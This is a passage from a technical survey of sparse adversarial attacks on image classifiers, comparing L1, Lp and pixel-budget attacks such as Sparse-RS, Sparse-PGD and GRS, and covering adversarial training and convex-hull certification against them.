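In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) report a much larger drop. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, l1-APGD succeeded on 84.0% of images with a budget of 12 and no cap, but on 32.6% with a budget of about 48 and caps that averaged 12/255. On a CIFAR-100 network, the rate fell from 88.9% to 49.2%. They warn that the comparison does not isolate the cap's effect because the budgets differ. But a larger budget can only add to the available perturbations, and the capped attack had the larger one, so the drop must come from the cap or from a less effective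 search.

In their main experiment, Shirian and Vadaei studied how best to distribute the budget under these caps. Using the whole budget requires changing at least about a third of the coordinates, so these perturbations are not sparse. On ten adversarially trained networks, three standard gradient attacks spread their changes almost evenly, with about 11% of the total change on the 10% of pixels where the network was most sensitive. They added a reward for changing pixels with above-average gradients, which raised that share to between 19% and 30%. The success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than that of the best standard attack.

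Concentrating the changes more did not always raise success. On one CIFAR-10 network, a moderate reward raised success from 10.2% to 20.6%, but a stronger one, which concentrated the changes further, raised it only to 14.7%. Rewarding randomly chosen pixels raised success to 14.2%, so part of the benefit came from distributing the changes unevenly rather than from finding sensitive pixels. On another CIFAR-10 network, the guided attack succeeded on 18.0% of images, compared with 32.6% for l1-APGD adapted to the same caps.

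### Norms between L1 and L2

An attacker can replace the hard cap with a norm that penalises large changes more than L1 does. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied p from 1 to 2 in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. Smoothness here means that neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts.

They tested nine convolutional and transformer networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a flower dataset and a German traffic sign dataset. Budgets for different values of p are not directly comparable, so for each network, dataset and p they chose the budget that cut accuracy to a third of its original value.

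Two measures of sparsity allow for tiny changes that an L0 count would treat like large ones. The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, is 0 when all coordinates change equally and approaches 1 when one coordinate has the whole change. The Hoyer measure runs from 0 to 1 in the same way:

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|\delta\|_1/\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}.$$

The ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm is the square root of the effective support, so the median effective supports of 37 and 90 on CIFAR-10 give Hoyer values of about 0.91 and 0.84. The capped perturbations are still sparse by this measure.

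Two of the three smoothness measures record how much a perturbation changes under a blur or a filter that removes fine detail. The third records how well a linear approximation predicts each pixel's change from its neighbours. Duhme and colleagues rescaled all five measures to run from 0 to 1 and chose the p that maximised the lowest of the five.

The best values of p were mostly between 1.3 and 1.5. They clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks, but varied more for transformers and were usually between 1.4 and 1.5. Smoothness increased with p up to about 1.4 and then levelled off. Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3, though one might expect it to fall steadily as p increases.

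The geometry of the balls does not explain this peak. In the earlier linear example with weights of 3, 1 and −2, the steepest coordinate's share of the change falls steadily as p rises, to 78% at p = 1.3. Duhme and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to a change of algorithm. They used l1-APGD at p = 1 and another attack, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, for every larger p. Even at p = 1.01, where the ball is nearly the same as at p = 1, Auto-Frank-Wolfe changed fewer pixels than l1-APGD on most networks. But the switch cannot fully explain the peak, because on adversarially trained networks sparsity was highest near p = 1.3 and lower at p = 1.01, where the attack was also Auto-Frank-Wolfe.

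The preferred range also depends on using smoothness as a criterion. It does not show that p = 1.3 needs a smaller perturbation or fools more images, because the budgets were set so that all the attacks were equally successful.

Adversarial training had a different effect here than in the cap experiment, where l1-APGD needed large changes to individual coordinates against networks trained on L∞ attacks. Duhme and colleagues trained their networks on attacks with p between 1 and 2, and successful attacks near p = 1 then had to change more of the image, in some cases almost all of it. How concentrated a successful attack has to be therefore seems to depend on the perturbations used in training.

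## Attacks with a fixed number of pixels

Under a pixel budget, the attacker may change at most k pixels but may give each of them any colour, whereas a cap limits how far each coordinate can change. The attacker therefore has to choose both the pixels and their new colours, and a gradient is a much less reliable guide to these choices than to small changes.

### The pixels and their eight extreme colours

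A 32 by 32 image has about 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels. Once the attacker chooses a set, the allowed perturbations form a box, which is convex. Each corner of the box makes every chosen pixel black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta or cyan, the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are each 0 or 1. The box therefore has 8²⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁸.

The earlier results for linear margins and convex classes apply to this box, so in both cases, if any recolouring of the chosen pixels succeeds, one at a corner of the box does too. For other classifiers, an intermediate colour may succeed even when all the extreme ones fail.

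A perturbation that uses only extreme colours sets every coordinate it changes to 0 or 1, so it is a corner of the allowed set whose L1 budget equals its L1 norm. But a random extreme colour moves each channel by half its range on average, so 20 such pixels have an average L1 norm of 30, compared with the usual L1 budget of 12. An attacker with a pixel budget has no reason to keep the L1 norm small, so successful pixel attacks do not test the first-contact claim.

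### Why a whole-pixel change is not small

If the margin were linear, its gradient would determine which k pixels to change and what colours to give them. The sign of the slope in each channel would show whether to set that channel to its minimum or maximum. For each pixel, the attacker would multiply the size of each channel's slope by the distance to that extreme, add the results over the three channels, and recolour the k pixels with the largest totals.

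In a network, the slopes change as the pixel changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a new preprint that introduces an attack called gradient-guided random search (GRS), gives a bound on the resulting error. Let g be the margin's gradient with respect to one pixel's channels, and v the change to that pixel. Suppose g changes by at most λ per unit of L2 distance that the pixel moves. The true change in the margin, Δm, then satisfies

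$$|\Delta m - g \cdot v| \;\le\; \frac{\lambda \|v\|_2^2}{2} \;\le\; \frac{3\lambda}{2}.$$

The prediction g · v assumes that the gradient stays at g throughout the change. After a fraction t of the change, the gradient can have shifted by up to λt‖v‖₂, so the prediction error grows at a rate of at most λt‖v‖₂². Integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the first bound. The second holds because no channel can change by more than 1.

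The predicted gain grows in proportion to the change, but the error bound grows with the square of the change. A change of 8/255 per channel is about 32 times smaller than a change of 1, so its predicted gain is about 32 times smaller and its error bound is about 1,000 times smaller.

For example, suppose that brightening a grey pixel by t changes the margin by −2t + 2.5t². Brightening it by 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.175, close to the drop of 0.2 predicted from the gradient. Brightening it by 1 raises the margin by 0.5, although the predicted change is a drop of 2.

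If the predicted gain from recolouring a pixel exceeds 3λ/2, the bound guarantees that the change helps; otherwise it gives no guarantee. GRS does not estimate λ. The gradient of a ReLU network also jumps at the edges of linear regions, so no finite λ covers a change that crosses an edge. The bound therefore explains how the gradient can fail to predict the effect of recolouring a whole pixel, but measurements are needed to show how often this happens.

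### Attacks that measure instead of predicting

Croce and Hein (2019) introduced CornerSearch in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. The attack uses only the network's scores. It first tries all eight extreme colours at every pixel, which takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. For each incorrect class, it ranks these one-pixel changes by how much they raise that class's score relative to the correct class's score. If no single change succeeds, it tries random combinations of top-ranked changes, favouring those ranked highest. It starts with two pixels and adds more until the predicted class changes or the attack reaches its limit.

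CornerSearch measures the effect of recolouring each pixel, so errors in the gradient do not affect it. But it assumes that changes which work well separately also work well together. On a CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 99.56% of images and changed a median of two pixels, compared with 12 for SparseFool. For a 224 by 224 image, though, trying every colour at every pixel takes more than 400,000 queries.

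Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, skip the ranking and search at random:

1. The attack picks k pixels at random and gives each a random extreme colour.
2. It swaps some of these pixels for others, again in random extreme colours.
3. It queries the scores and keeps the swap only if the loss has fallen. For most networks, this loss is the margin.
4. It repeats the last two steps, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on, until the class changes or the queries run out.

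Sparse-RS does not use gradients to predict which changes will help, so a misleading gradient cannot harm it, but most of the random swaps it tries do not help.

On ImageNet, with 50 pixels (0.1% of the image) and 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS reduced robust accuracy to 1.8% on VGG-16 and 4.2% on ResNet-50. PGD₀, a white-box attack, left robust accuracy at 13.0% and 18.8%. CornerSearch left it at 18% and 28% on a smaller sample, even with 600,000 queries. When Sparse-RS could change 150 pixels, it fooled VGG-16 on every image, with a median of 25 queries. Croce and colleagues attribute the weakness of the gradient attacks to the disconnected choices that an L0 budget creates, which methods built for continuous sets handle poorly.

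### Attacks that make the choice of pixels continuous

PGD₀ takes a gradient step on all pixels and then projects the result onto the pixel budget, roughly by keeping the k pixels that have moved farthest. An unchanged pixel can replace one of them only if a single step moves it farther than the kept pixel has moved over many steps. This helps explain why the attack often gets stuck, as *Sparse-PGD* reports.

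Sparse-PGD separates the two choices by writing the perturbation as

$$\delta = p \odot m,$$

where p contains a proposed change for every pixel and the mask m is 1 at the k chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means that each change is multiplied by its pixel's mask value. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so the attack gives every pixel a continuous score, adjusts the scores with gradient steps and selects the k highest. It adjusts the changes in p with sign-of-gradient steps, as an L∞ attack does. If the selection stays the same for three iterations without success, the attack redraws the scores at random.

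The projected version of Sparse-PGD adjusts only the changes at selected pixels. The unprojected version also adjusts the proposed changes at unselected pixels, so it explores new sets of pixels better but is less faithful to the perturbation actually applied to the input.

Both versions change colours gradually, so the gradient's error per step is smaller than for a full recolouring. But selecting a different pixel can still cause a large change in one step, and Sparse-PGD accepts the new selection even when it raises the margin.

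Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, instead replace the L0 count with a smooth function:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, while a change of 0.01 counts as only 0.09. This function is nearly flat for large changes, so it pushes small changes towards zero but has little effect on large ones. The L1 norm penalises every further increase at the same rate and, unlike this function, is convex.

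In each iteration, σ-zero takes a gradient step and then zeroes every change smaller than a threshold. It raises the threshold while the image is misclassified and lowers it when the image is classified correctly. A bad gradient step can undo a success, but the attack stores the sparsest successful perturbation. Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero outperforms other sparse attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It is a MinNorm attack and counts coordinates rather than pixels, so comparisons at a fixed pixel budget put it at a disadvantage.

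### Sparse-AutoAttack

*Sparse-PGD* combines both versions of its attack with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. Each attack gets 10,000 iterations, and an image counts as robust only if all three fail. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 pixels.

| Network trained against | PGD₀ | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Ensemble |
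|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attacks | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ attacks | 21.4% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 6.7% |
| L2 attacks | 17.2% | 10.5% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| L1 attacks | 39.8% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |

Each of the three members is the strongest on at least one of the networks trained against attacks. Random search does best on the L∞ network, which suggests that the gradient is misleading there, while Sparse-PGD does best on the other two. The ensemble beats every member on all three networks, so the members fail on partly different images.

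On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the ensemble of all three attacks took 148 minutes for 1,000 images. Separately, the two versions of Sparse-PGD took 42 and 45 minutes, and Sparse-RS took 59 minutes. CornerSearch took 604 minutes.

### How often the gradient is right

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures how well the gradient predicts the effects of whole-pixel changes on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks. For each network, a search for adversarial pixels ran until just before step 1,000 on images kept out of the main evaluation. The test then took 64 images on which the search had not yet succeeded and changed one pixel at a time, recolouring each unused pixel and restoring each used one. It compared the true changes in the margin with the gradient's predictions.

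| | Undefended CIFAR-10 network | Nine robust CIFAR-10 networks | Five ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient's colour is the best of the eight | 23% | 26–36% | 15–23% |
| Correlation between predicted and true effect of adding a pixel | −0.09 | 0.10 to 0.28 | −0.21 to 0.04 |
| Rank correlation for removing a pixel | 0.14 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 0.43 to 0.65 |

If the margin were linear, the gradient would always give the best colour and the correlations would be 1. A random choice among the eight corners of the colour cube gives the best colour 12.5% of the time. On the robust CIFAR-10 networks, the gradient gives it two to three times as often, but is still wrong in about two cases out of three. On ImageNet, it does only slightly better than chance.

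The gradient's choice of colour is imperfect but still useful. At randomly chosen pixels, the gradient's colour lowered the margin 1.3 to 3.0 times as often as a random extreme colour on the robust CIFAR-10 networks, and 1.06 to 1.22 times as often on ImageNet.

The gradient is a worse guide to which pixel to add. On a robust ImageNet ResNet-18, the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted gains should have lowered the margin by an average of 0.074, but they raised it by 0.020. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, the top 0.1% did lower the margin, but by 0.072 instead of the predicted 0.461. The margin often curves strongly along pixels where its slope is large, so ranking pixels by slope times room to change can put the least predictable ones first.

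On two networks trained against Sparse-PGD, the correlations for adding and removing pixels are both negative, and the gradient picks the best colour in only 11% and 13% of cases.

On ImageNet, predictions are much better for removing a pixel than for adding one, although removal can be just as large a change. The error bound alone does not explain this difference, because it has the same form in both cases. Perhaps the margin curves less along the pixels that the search has kept.

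These figures come from images that had survived almost 1,000 steps of attack, by which point the search may have used up the easiest gains. The gradient may be more reliable for vulnerable images or early in a search. The colour test also compares only the eight extremes, so it does not show that the best of them beats every intermediate colour. Indirect evidence suggests that little is lost by using only the extremes, because a version of GRS that used a quarter of its steps to adjust colours was no stronger than one that used them all to swap pixels.

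### Letting the true loss decide

GRS combines the gradient's suggestions with the acceptance rule of Sparse-RS. Like Sparse-RS, it starts with k random pixels and swaps fewer of them as the search goes on. In each step, it does the following:

1. It predicts the gain from each unused pixel and the current contribution of each used one.
2. It draws pixels to add, with a mild preference for large predicted gains, and pixels to remove, with a stronger preference for small contributions.
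3. It gives each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient's signs suggest.
4. It runs the network on the result. If the loss has fallen, it keeps the swap and computes new predictions from the new gradient. If not, it returns to the previous set and does not propose the same pixels again until it has accepted another swap or is running out of pixels to try.

The last step prevents much of the harm from wrong predictions, because a good prediction is kept and a bad one wastes one step without making the current perturbation worse.

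Suppose, as an idealised example, that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels help the attack equally, and that the attacker can change 20 pixels and needs 10 helpful ones to succeed. If the gradient reveals nothing about which pixels help and the attacker accepts every new set, fewer than one set in 70 million succeeds. An attacker who swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps. Finding the first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps, and finding the tenth takes only about 45 because the attacker keeps the helpful pixels already found.

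The mild preference in step 2 limits the harm when the gradient ranks helpful pixels below average. GRS is only 1.28 times as likely to propose adding a pixel with a predicted gain one standard deviation above the mean as one with an average predicted gain. If predicted gains are normally distributed and those of the helpful pixels average one standard deviation below the mean, this preference reduces the rate of useful proposals by at most 25%. Under the same assumptions, the stronger preference that GRS uses for removals could reduce it by up to 78%.

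On the three robust convolutional ImageNet networks, real predictions give a few pixels such extreme gains that the top 1% of pixels receive 18% to 24% of the proposals even under the mild preference. The ban on repeated proposals forces GRS to try other pixels. Without it, robust accuracy on these networks was 1.1 to 2.0 percentage points higher.

Accepting only swaps that improve the attack has a far larger effect than how the attack chooses pixels and colours. When GRS accepted every swap, robust accuracy rose by 11.5 to 29.2 points on five CIFAR-10 tests and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on ImageNet. In a simpler version of GRS tested on CIFAR-10, replacing the gradient's colours with random ones weakened the attack by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing pixels at random weakened it by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

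This comparison does not show that accepting every step weakens Sparse-PGD as much. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, GRS without its acceptance rule left 26.1% of images correctly classified, while the projected version of Sparse-PGD left 9.4%. Accepting every step weakens GRS more because its proposals are rough and it relies on the true loss to filter them.

### GRS against the ensemble

The main evaluation has 18 settings: 13 on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 5, 10 or 20 pixels, and five on ImageNet, with a budget of 50 pixels. On 17 of them, GRS matched or beat the best single attack in sparse-AutoAttack, and its robust accuracy was at most one point above the full ensemble's. GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble on eight settings and significantly weaker on one, according to a test on the images that only one of the two attacks broke. The table shows robust accuracy on seven settings.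 The Sparse-PGD column gives the better of its two runs.

| Dataset and network | Pixels | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
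| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 50 | 10.5% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT-S12 | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

The L2-trained network in the third row is the setting where GRS was significantly weaker. On the network in the fourth row, GRS beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points even though the gradient's predictions are worse than useless, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does not establish why.

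GRS also needs less computation than the ensemble. If a forward pass through the network counts as one unit and a backward pass, which computes the gradient, counts as two, each step of GRS or Sparse-PGD takes three units and each query of Sparse-RS takes one. With 10,000 steps per attack, the ensemble therefore uses up to seven units for every three that GRS uses. In timed runs on CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, and the three members of the ensemble together took 527 to 699 seconds.

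The saving is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the timed comparison ran every member on all images, while the ensemble normally passes an image to the next member only if the previous one has failed. On the L∞-trained network in the table, the ensemble's first member leaves 15.7% of images for the other two.

These results come from a single preprint whose code has been promised for release, so other researchers have yet to check them. GRS also misses some adversarial perturbations. Across the CIFAR-10 settings, the ensemble broke 263 images that GRS missed, while GRS broke 455 that the ensemble missed. On the ImageNet XCiT, the two together reduced robust accuracy to 23.4%, three percentage points lower than GRS alone.

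## Training and certifying against sparse changes

A linear classifier that has to withstand L1 attacks should not rely heavily on any single coordinate. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the worst perturbation of L1 norm ε lowers its margin to

$$m(x) - \varepsilon \max_i |w_i|.$$

Training against L1 attacks therefore means making this lowered margin large, which penalises the largest absolute weight. The defender does not need to run an attack during training, because the formula already gives the attack's effect on the margin.

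### Spreading the weights of a linear classifier

Take the input (1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and two weight vectors with an L2 length of 1, and leave out the constant term.

| | w = (1, 0, 0, 0) | w = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 0.95 |
| Margin after the worst L1 change of 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| L1 distance to the boundary | 1 | 1.9 |
| L2 distance | 1 | 0.95 |
| L∞ distance | 1 | 0.475 |

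Spreading the weights lowers the margin by 5% but nearly doubles the L1 distance. It also halves the L∞ distance, because many small changes can now add up.

The penalty depends only on the largest weight. Once training has shrunk that weight to the size of the next largest, it has to shrink both together to lower the penalty further, so L1-robust training tends to produce ties. A perturbation spread evenly across tied weights does as much damage as one at a corner, so a good defence against corner perturbations also removes their advantage over spread ones.

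Training against L∞ attacks penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead. Like the limit in the lasso, this penalty favours a few nonzero weights, but a defence against sparse changes needs the opposite. Training against L2 attacks penalises the L2 length, which is the same for both vectors in the table.

### Training networks against L1 attacks

For a deep network, no simple formula gives the worst perturbation, so adversarial training has to search for it. The aim is to find network weights θ that solve

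$$\min_\theta \; \text{average over images of } \max_{\delta} \; \text{loss}(\theta,\, x + \delta),$$

where δ ranges over the allowed perturbations. Each training step attacks a batch of images and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the results. The attack has to be fast because it runs on every batch, and the network learns to resist only the kinds of perturbation that the attack finds.

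The first attempts to train networks with L1 attacks went badly. Croce and Hein describe two from 2020, both using PGD. Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had masked gradients, and its true robust accuracy at ε = 12 was below 8%. Liu and colleagues' network had less than half the robust accuracy under the boundary-following attack B&B that it had under PGD. This problem, in which a network resists the attack used in training but not other attacks, is known as catastrophic overfitting. Croce and Hein also ran into it in their own experiments, even when PGD took several steps per image.

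Croce and Hein suspect that the standard L1 attack produces perturbations that all change a similar number of coordinates, so the network is never trained on the rest of the allowed set. l1-APGD varies this number as it runs. For training, they used 10 steps per image and started with 5% of the coordinates, or about 154, instead of the usual 20%. A ResNet-18 trained this way with ε = 12 had a robust accuracy of 60.3% under l1-AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for the best earlier network. They leave open why l1-APGD avoids the failure.

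A later study by Jiang and colleagues (2023) supports a similar explanation. According to *Sparse-PGD*, they found that l1-AutoAttack can fool networks with non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE misses. Their training method, Fast-EG-$\ell_1$, builds perturbations with L2 geometry instead of moving a few coordinates at a time.

The linear case suggests why non-sparse perturbations matter more after training. If training flattens the steepest slopes, the attacker gains less by concentrating the budget on them. Duhme and colleagues found that successful attacks near p = 1 had to change more of the image after adversarial training, which fits this explanation. The claim that the optimal perturbation is sparse may therefore hold less well for networks trained against L1 attacks than for undefended ones.

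### Training against pixel changes

Croce and Hein's PGD₀ was an early choice for training against a pixel budget, but the resulting networks did poorly against stronger sparse attacks. *Sparse-PGD* instead uses its own attack in two training methods. The first, sAT, trains on the perturbed images. The second, sTRADES, uses a trade-off loss that rewards correct predictions on clean images and penalises any change in the prediction when the image is perturbed. Both methods run 20 iterations of the attack in every training step.

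*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* evaluates two CIFAR-10 networks, both trained with a budget of 120 pixels. The table shows their robust accuracy at 20 pixels. The first column gives the result for the better of Sparse-PGD's two versions, and the last column counts an image as robust only if both sparse-AutoAttack and GRS fail on it.

| Training | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | All attacks |
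|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 75.0% | 35.2% | 31.9% |
| sTRADES | 80.5% | 61.4% | 56.3% |

The sAT network classifies fewer than half as many images correctly under a random search without gradients as it does under Sparse-PGD, the attack used in training. Both networks appear to have overfitted to Sparse-PGD to some extent, although much of their robustness is real.

Running 20 attack iterations per step makes training slow. Zhong, Huang and Liu tried a single iteration in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025). Robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack with 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

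To find the cause, they scaled the one-step perturbations down and measured accuracy at each strength. These are the results for a network trained with one-step sAT and a budget of 20 pixels:

| Share of the perturbation applied | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 90.4% |

The network does better on fully perturbed images than on clean ones, perhaps because it has learned to read the correct class from the perturbation. Shrinking the perturbation fools the network on some images, but its accuracy never falls below 69%, while sparse-AutoAttack brings it to zero. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack mainly chooses the wrong pixels, not the wrong size of change. Earlier research had traced catastrophic overfitting in L2 and L∞ training to the size of the change. Several remedies from that research, such as adapting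 the step size, failed or did not help enough in training against sparse changes.

Training with a larger pixel budget improves the choice of pixels somewhat, but it can make training unstable. With one-step sAT and a budget of 120 pixels, accuracy on clean images was only 32.5%, and robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack was still zero.

Zhong and colleagues attribute part of the problem to sudden jumps in the gradient that guides training. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst perturbations of the same image under two sets of network weights, θ₁ and θ₂. Under smoothness assumptions, they show that the training gradients at θ₁ and θ₂ differ by at most

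$$A\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + B\,\|\delta_1 - \delta_2\| + C,$$

where A, B and C are constants that depend on the network. A small weight update makes the first term small. However, it can also make a different set of pixels the most harmful, in which case the second term stays large.

The second term can be much larger for a pixel (L0) budget than for other budgets. Under the common CIFAR-10 budgets listed by Zhong and colleagues, two allowed perturbations can be at most 26.8 apart in L2 distance for L0 (budget of 360 coordinates), 6.9 for L1 (24), 1.0 for L2 (0.5) and 3.5 for L∞ (8/255). These are upper limits, and the worst perturbation may move less in a typical update.

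Their method, Fast-LS-$\ell_0$, smooths the training loss by using a trade-off loss and soft labels. The trade-off loss includes a clean-image term, which involves no perturbation and so adds no jumps of this kind. Soft labels give some of the target probability to classes other than the correct one. Zhong and colleagues report that Fast-LS-$\ell_0$ prevents catastrophic overfitting and greatly narrows the gap between one-step and multi-step training. The one-step results above also suggest that a trade-off loss helps, since sTRADES kept 31.0% robust accuracy while sAT kept none.

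### Whether robustness carries over between norms

Networks trained against L2 or L∞ attacks gain some robustness to sparse changes, but much less than networks trained against sparse changes directly. The table combines results on CIFAR-10 from Croce and Hein, who used l1-AutoAttack, with the pixel results from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. The pixel results again count only images that survive both the ensemble and GRS. The L1 and pixel columns cover different networks. The L∞ row leaves out the defence by Xiao and colleagues, which masks gradients.

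| Trained against | L1, ε = 8 | L1, ε = 12 | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 attacks | 70.6% | 60.3% | – |
| L1, L2 and L∞ attacks | 58.2–60.6% | 46.5–51.9% | – |
| L2 attacks | 42.9–50.7% | 24.0–31.0% | 3.9–11.1% |
| L∞ attacks | 16.0–30.1% | 4.9–15.1% | 2.6–7.4% |
| Sparse-PGD | – | – | 31.9–56.3% |

For comparison, attacks on an undefended network succeed on almost every image with an L1 budget of 4 or by changing 10 pixels. L1 training also gives some robustness to pixel changes. In the earlier tests with sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels, the L1-trained network had more than twice the robust accuracy of the L∞- and L2-trained ones.

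L2 and L∞ training does not include the sparse perturbations used in these tests. A perturbation with an L1 norm of 12 fits in an L2 ball of radius 0.5 only if its effective support is at least 576 coordinates, and in an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 only if it changes at least 383 coordinates. Resistance to sparser perturbations is therefore a side effect of training.

The linear analysis may explain why this side effect is stronger for L2. Unlike L2 training, L∞ training favours a few large weights, which an L1 attacker can exploit. This explains at most part of the difference, because networks are not linear and the tested networks also differ in architecture and training data.

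On ImageNet, L∞ training gave ResNet-50 little protection against pixel changes. Under the combined attacks with 20 pixels, an undefended ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 15.0%, and two L∞-trained versions had 14.8% and 16.9%. With 50 pixels, the undefended network had 2.0% and both L∞-trained versions had 6.1%. An L∞-trained XCiT-S12 did much better, with 42.9% at 20 pixels and 23.4% at 50. But the comparison includes no undefended XCiT, so the difference may come from the architecture.

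### Why safe corners prove nothing

These robust accuracies are only upper bounds. A certificate is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the class, so the share of certified images is a lower bound.

Testing every corner of the allowed set and finding them all safe does not give a certificate for a non-linear network. Suppose the attacker may change one grey pixel, whose value v is now 0, and the margin is

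$$m = |v - 0.5| - 0.1.$$

A network with two ReLUs can compute this margin. The margin is 0.4 at both v = 0 and v = 1, but the network misclassifies every v between 0.4 and 0.6. The convex-class lemma does not rule this out because the correct class has a gap and so is not convex.

Many verifiers, programs that search for certificates, avoid this problem by replacing the margin with a linear function that never exceeds it on the allowed set. If the linear function's minimum over the set is positive, the margin is positive everywhere in the set. A linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, so this step only requires checking the corners.

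To build such a function, a verifier encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input v lies between −1 and 1, the upper line can be (v + 1)/2 and the lower line 0. At v = 0, the upper line gives 0.5, although the true output is 0. A narrower range for v reduces this error, and if v cannot change sign, the ReLU is linear over the range, so there is no error. The verifier computes these ranges layer by layer from the set of allowed inputs, so an accurate description of that set improves the bounds throughout the network.

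### The convex hull of a pixel budget

An L0 budget is awkward for this method because the allowed set is not convex. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) derives the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it.

For an image with one channel, let $s_i(y)$ be the share of its room that pixel i has used in the altered image y. The share is 0 if the pixel is unchanged and 1 if it has reached 0 or 1 from somewhere else. A pixel that has gone from 0.2 to 0.6 has used half of its upward room of 0.8. For a budget of k pixels, the hull consists of all images in the image box that satisfy

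$$s_1(y) + \dots + s_d(y) \le k.$$

The sum is the L1 norm with each change divided by the largest change the image box allows in that direction. It is also the convex envelope of the L0 count on the box.

The first step of the proof is that any image with at most k changed pixels satisfies the constraint, because at most k of its shares are nonzero and none exceeds 1. Each share is a convex function of the pixel's value, so the constraint defines a convex set, which therefore contains the convex hull of these images.

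For the other direction, we need to show that every corner of this convex set changes at most k pixels:

1. If two shares lie strictly between 0 and 1, we can raise one and lower the other by the same small amount, in either direction. The image lies midway between the two results, so it is not a corner.
2. If exactly one share lies strictly between 0 and 1, the sum is not a whole number and must be below k. We can then move that pixel slightly either way, so the image is not a corner.
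3. At a corner, every share is therefore 0 or 1, and at most k of them are 1.

Every point of the set is a weighted average of its corners, and every corner is within the pixel budget, so the set is contained in the hull.

For example, let x = (0.2, 0.5) and k = 1. The L0 set is a cross through x, and its convex hull is a kite with corners (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (0.2, 0) and (0.2, 1). The image (0.6, 0.75) moves each pixel halfway to its maximum of 1, so it lies on an edge of the kite. It exceeds the budget because it changes two pixels, but it is midway between (1, 0.5) and (0.2, 1), which each change only one.

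In a colour image, a pixel's share is the largest of its three channels' shares, because changing one channel uses as much of the pixel budget as changing all three.

### An exact bound for linear functions

Extending the allowed L0 set to its convex hull does not change the minimum of a linear function. The function's value at any point of the hull is a weighted average of its values at points in the L0 set, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

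The bound is also easy to compute. As in a pixel attack on a linear margin, each pixel's largest drop is slope times room, summed over its channels, and the minimum is the value at the original image minus the k largest drops. Chiang et al. and Xu et al. used this bound in 2020 for single-channel images with values between 0 and 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extend it to colour images and other ranges.

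In the earlier example with slopes of 5, −3 and 2, the three drops are 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. Suppose the linear function starts at 1.8 and the attacker may change two pixels.

| Set used for the bound | Largest total drop | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| L0 set or its hull | 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Rescaled L1 constraint without the box | 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Image box without the L1 constraint | 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.1 | −0.3 |

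Only the hull gives a certificate. Without the box, the attacker could move the most harmful pixel twice as far as the valid range allows.

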